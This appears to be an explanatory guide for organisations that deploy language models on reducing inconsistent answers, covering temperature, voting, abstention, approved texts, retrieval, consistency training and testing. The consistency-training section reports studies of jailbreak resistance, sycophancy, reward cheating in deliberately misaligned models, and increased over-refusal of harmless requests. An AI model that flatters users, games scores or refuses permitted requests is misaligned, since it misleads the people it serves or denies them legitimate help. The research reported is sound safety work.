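A deployer is the company, hospital or agency that puts a model into use. It usually can't rebuild the model, but it can choose the model's settings, how many times the model answers each question, which documents the model is given and which answers reach users. Some deployers can also train the model further. Each of these measures reduces some kinds of contradiction but has little effect on others.

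### Fixed settings

Lowering the temperature is the easiest measure. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. A low temperature can also make small models more accurate. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct got 64.5% of a set of exam questions right at temperature 0.3 and 61.6% at 1.0. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.5% at both temperatures.

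Rounding causes the variation that remains at temperature zero. Thinking Machines measured it by asking a large Qwen 3 model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but even a harmless difference can affect what the model writes next.

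The order of addition normally varies with the batch size because this makes the server faster. Thinking Machines rewrote the operations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. With the fixed order, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short texts, although the engineers hadn't put much effort into speed.

Identical output also requires an unchanged system. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors that run a model can change its responses. A deployer that rents a model over the internet usually controls neither, so it depends on the provider for exact repeatability.

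Repeatability lets an auditor rerun a disputed case and get the same answer the customer got. But two customers who phrase a question differently can still get conflicting answers, because repeatability only applies to identical prompts.

### Majority votes

Taking a majority vote over several runs at a temperature above zero reduces errors that vary by chance, as it did for the erratic model. But it helps only on questions that the model gets right more than half the time. If a model has a 40% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of 11 only about 25%, even though the larger vote gives a more consistent answer.

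Taking a vote across rewordings of a question can also correct errors that depend on the phrasing. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% on school maths problems across all wordings, while the majority result was right for 93.6% of them. Voting raised accuracy on these problems for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 percentage points. On competition maths problems, three of the four weakest models did slightly worse with voting.

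The benefit disappears if you compare the vote with the benchmark's original wording. On the school maths problems, 12 of the 13 models scored at least slightly higher on the original wording than with a vote. For a deployer, the average across wordings is the better comparison, because customers' questions aren't worded like a benchmark's.

Taking a vote among five answers costs about five times as much as generating one, though the program can run the requests at the same time to avoid a longer wait. The answers also have to be easy to compare. If a clinic generates several drafts of a letter to a patient, it can take a vote on the decision in them, such as whether the patient should see a doctor, but not on the full text. It can then send a draft that contains the winning decision. An agent has to take the vote before it acts. Voting doesn't correct errors that the model makes consistently.

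### Self-paraphrasing

A deployer can have the model write several rewordings of the user's question and then answer with all of them in its context, instead of sending several requests. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA, where a model can decline to answer. Writing the rewordings and answering in a single request worked about as well as using two.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined, before → after |
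|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

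Faghih and colleagues conclude that the method improved six of the seven models, because those six gave more right answers. But GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about nine extra wrong answers for every extra right one, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. Writing the rewordings may mainly have made it less likely to decline to answer.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining scores zero, GPT-3.5 Turbo gains 3.1 points per 100 questions from its extra right answers and loses 28.7 × *c* from its extra wrong ones. Its score therefore rises only if *c* is below about 0.11, which might be reasonable for a quiz game but not for a pharmacy. If *c* is 1, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o improve. Faghih and colleagues count GPT-4o as the exception, but it gave 6.6 fewer wrong answers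 per 100 questions and 2.5 fewer right ones.

The results also don't show whether self-paraphrasing makes a model more consistent. To find out, a tester would have to apply it to several users' wordings of the same question and compare the final answers.

### Answering only when repeats agree

A system can also decline to answer when its repeated answers to a question disagree. Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model "sure" if at least nine answers matched. They thought requiring all ten to match would be excessive.

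The table applies their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct to 1,000 questions. The published percentages are rounded, so the counts are approximate.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything once, temperature 0.3 | 645 | 355 | 0 | 65% |
| Answer only if sure, temperature 0.3 | 580 | 220 | 200 | 73% |
| Answer only if sure, temperature 0.7 | 490 | 120 | 390 | 80% |
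| Answer only if sure, temperature 1.0 | 430 | 70 | 500 | 86% |

At temperature 1.0, this policy avoids 285 of the 355 wrong answers, but it also loses 215 right ones and leaves half the questions for someone else to answer. At 0.3, the model repeats many wrong answers so consistently that the policy counts them as confident. At 1.0, more of those answers vary, so the system can catch them. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 avoids 150 more wrong answers but loses 150 more right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

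This measure may help much less with larger models. Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3 and got 81% of those right, hardly more than its overall accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B gained more at temperature 1.0, where declining 13% of the questions raised its accuracy from 82% to 88%. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that the larger models may have seen the questions during training, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

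Declining uncertain questions can even lower accuracy on the rest. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, a medical model called BioMistral 7B was right 33% of the time at temperature 1.0, but only 20% of the time on the questions it didn't decline. Another, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, improved from 70% to 79% at temperature 0.7 by answering only 60% of the questions. A hospital would have needed an answer key to predict which model would benefit.

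Pinhanez and colleagues say that sending the same question to a model repeatedly is often too expensive in practice. A deployer can save some of the cost by stopping early. For example, if it requires nine matching answers out of ten, it can stop when the first three all differ, because no answer can then reach nine. The deployer also has to pay people to handle the questions that the model declines.

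### One approved answer

Some questions, such as how long a customer has to return a coat, should get the same answer every time. A deployer can have staff write these answers once and use the model only to match each question to an approved answer. Two customers who ask about returns in different words should then read the same text. Unlike a stored copy of the model's own first answer, that text has been checked by a person.

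The model can still choose the wrong text, perhaps by giving the returns policy for shops to someone who bought the coat online. But this mistake is easier to test for than mistakes in free writing, because the number of texts is limited. Staff have to keep the texts up to date, and a mistake in one reaches every customer who needs that text. Pinhanez and colleagues say that in many countries, giving customers different answers to identical questions counts as deception or discrimination. They don't cite any laws, so a deployer would need to check the ones that apply to it.

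When there are too many questions to write answers for, a deployer can use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. This can reduce contradictions by giving the model the same facts each time, and it lets staff correct a fact by editing a document instead of retraining the model.

Retrieval can also add variation. A customer who writes "refund" and one who writes "send it back" may trigger searches that find different passages. If the collection contains both this year's policy and last year's, the two customers could get conflicting answers even from a model that summarises every passage perfectly. Deleting outdated documents may do more for consistency than changing the model. Irrelevant passages can also cause errors. In the *Lost in the Noise* tests, a random document was enough to lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score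 on science questions. A tester should record which passages the search found for each wording, to see whether a contradiction began with the search or with the model.

### Training for consistency

Training can reduce contradictions without extra requests for every question. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

loss = average of *d*( *f*(*x*, τ₁), *f*(*x*, τ₂) ).

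Here *x* is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, *f* is the model's output or internal state, and *d* measures how far apart the two results are. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The formula doesn't contain the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times has a loss of zero.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models on questions paired with a paraphrase. During training, each model had to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase and check that it would choose the same option for both. He then measured the spread (standard deviation) of each model's accuracy across three wordings of each question (the original and two paraphrases). He reports it on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point means half the average spread. The table converts his scores back into percentage points.

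| Model and subject | Spread, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 22.0 → 16.2 | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 26.4 → 20.1 | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 15.8 → 13.8 | 69.7% → 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 15.1 → 16.3 | 34.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B, general knowledge | 13.9 → 13.2 | 80.2% → 82.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B, maths | 4.5 → 3.5 | 94.2% → 95.1% |

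Consistency and accuracy each improved in five of the six comparisons. The exceptions were Llama, which became more consistent but less accurate at maths, and Mistral, which became more accurate but less consistent. A deployer that looked only at consistency would have chosen the less accurate version in both cases. Choi selected questions on which Llama's accuracy depended on the wording, so the spreads are probably larger than they would be for ordinary questions.

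Google DeepMind used consistency training to stop models from following a user's mistaken hint. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's answer to a plain question, added a hint such as "I like answer A", and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. After training, Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested wrong answer 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy without hints rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted hints better, improved from 86.0% to 89.2%.

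Training a model on its own answers seems to matter. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to keep refusing dangerous requests disguised as something else, such as a role-play. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9% of these requests on one test, down from 67.8%. But on another test, it answered 73.1% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, down from 98.1%. They think that adding harmless requests to the training would reduce this problem.

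This kind of training copies whatever the model does on the plain question, good or bad. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to prevent this. Africa and Mani tested the risk by applying seven training methods to models they had taught to misbehave. The training usually reduced cheating to get a high score, but it tended to make sycophancy worse. Sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

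Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that appear only with some prompts and reinforces stable ones. However, much of the improvement in their follow-up tests came from retraining the models on their own outputs, even without selecting the consistent ones, which complicates this explanation. The models were also artificial cases. Still, a deployer has reason to check for stable faults before consistency training, since it may make them more common.

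Another problem is that a model can learn to ignore correct hints. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on two small models. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Before training, the models had followed the correct hints on more than half of these questions, so ignoring them means losing some right answers. Still, a hint without a reason is only weak evidence, and a model should often ignore it.

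The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues put every hint before the question during training. When they later put hints at the end of the prompt, two of the four training methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. A customer who adds "I think it's B" after the question could therefore still mislead the model.

Consistency training requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers further training. The deployer also has to repeat the work when it moves to a new model.

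### Showing the disagreement

A system that finds conflicting answers could show them to the user. The experiments on trust suggest that this makes people less willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. A message such as "the answer was yes in seven of ten runs" may therefore not help people much in judging which answer is correct.

Telling users what the disagreement depends on is probably more useful. If a chatbot's answers about withholding rent differ because some assume that the tenant complained in writing, it should ask whether the tenant did. If the law is unsettled, a lawyer may want to see the best argument for each side. If the model gives different answers about a settled fact, such as the maximum dose of a medicine, showing both figures to a patient could be dangerous, and the system should use an approved text or refer the patient to a pharmacist.

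To find out why answers disagree, a deployer has to send several requests and compare the results. If a model does the comparing, it can make mistakes too, so staff should check a sample of its explanations.

### Testing before release

A deployer should test the complete system, with the model version, settings, instructions and documents that users will get. The best test questions come from real emails, calls and chats, with spelling mistakes and stray opinions left in. Faghih and colleagues call their own carefully checked paraphrases a conservative sample of how differently people write. If there are no records yet, the deployer can describe a situation to volunteers and have them write their own questions, which would vary more than rewordings of a finished sentence. The test should include the most common questions and the rare ones where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

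Two people who know the subject should decide separately whether all the wordings of a question call for the same answer. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous or lack a necessary fact, and the deployer should fix it or leave it out. Software can do a first check. Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if their program found, with at least 75% confidence, that it and the original implied each other. They also discarded paraphrases that were too similar to the original, but a deployer shouldn't copy this, because small differences such as a typo can change a model's advice.

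The system should then answer every wording several times. Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting three figures: average accuracy across wordings, the share of questions the model gets right in every wording, and the share it gets right in at least one. A large gap between the last two suggests that the model can often produce the right answer, but not reliably. The deployer should report consistency separately from these figures. In this invented example, a company tests 200 questions.

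| Answers across all wordings and repeats | Questions | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 150 | No change |
| Conflicting, mostly right | 24 | Majority vote |
| Conflicting, mostly wrong | 10 | Decline when answers disagree |
| Always the same wrong answer | 16 | Approved text |

The model is consistent on 166 questions (83%) but always right on only 150 (75%). If the company reported only the first figure, the 16 stable errors would count as successes. The company should also hold back some questions for a final test after it has chosen its remedies, because a remedy can work on the questions used to develop it and fail on others. If the company has trained the model to resist pressure, it should include correct hints as well as wrong ones and put them in different places, as Gupta and colleagues suggest.

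The deployer should set the highest error rate it will accept before it sees the results, and base it on the cost of an error. Suppose a reply from staff costs £4 and is always right, while a wrong automatic answer costs £50 on average to correct. Ignoring the cost of running the model, automatic answers save money only if fewer than 8% (4/50) of them are wrong. If a wrong answer costs £20, the limit is 20%. Llama 3 8B Instruct was wrong on about 14% of the questions it answered with high confidence at temperature 1.0, so it would meet the 20% limit but not the 8% limit.

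A deployer should set a separate limit for dangerous errors, because an average could hide them. A clinic, for example, should count separately how often the system wrongly tells patients to stay at home. It also needs to test enough questions to detect rare errors. If a system makes such an error on 1% of questions, it still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without one (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding no errors in 300 questions is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Asking the same 300 questions ten times would not replace 3,000 different questions, because a stable error will show up every time or not at all.

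The results apply only to the system the deployer tested. The deployer should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the documents change, and regularly run a small part of it in case the provider makes an unannounced change.
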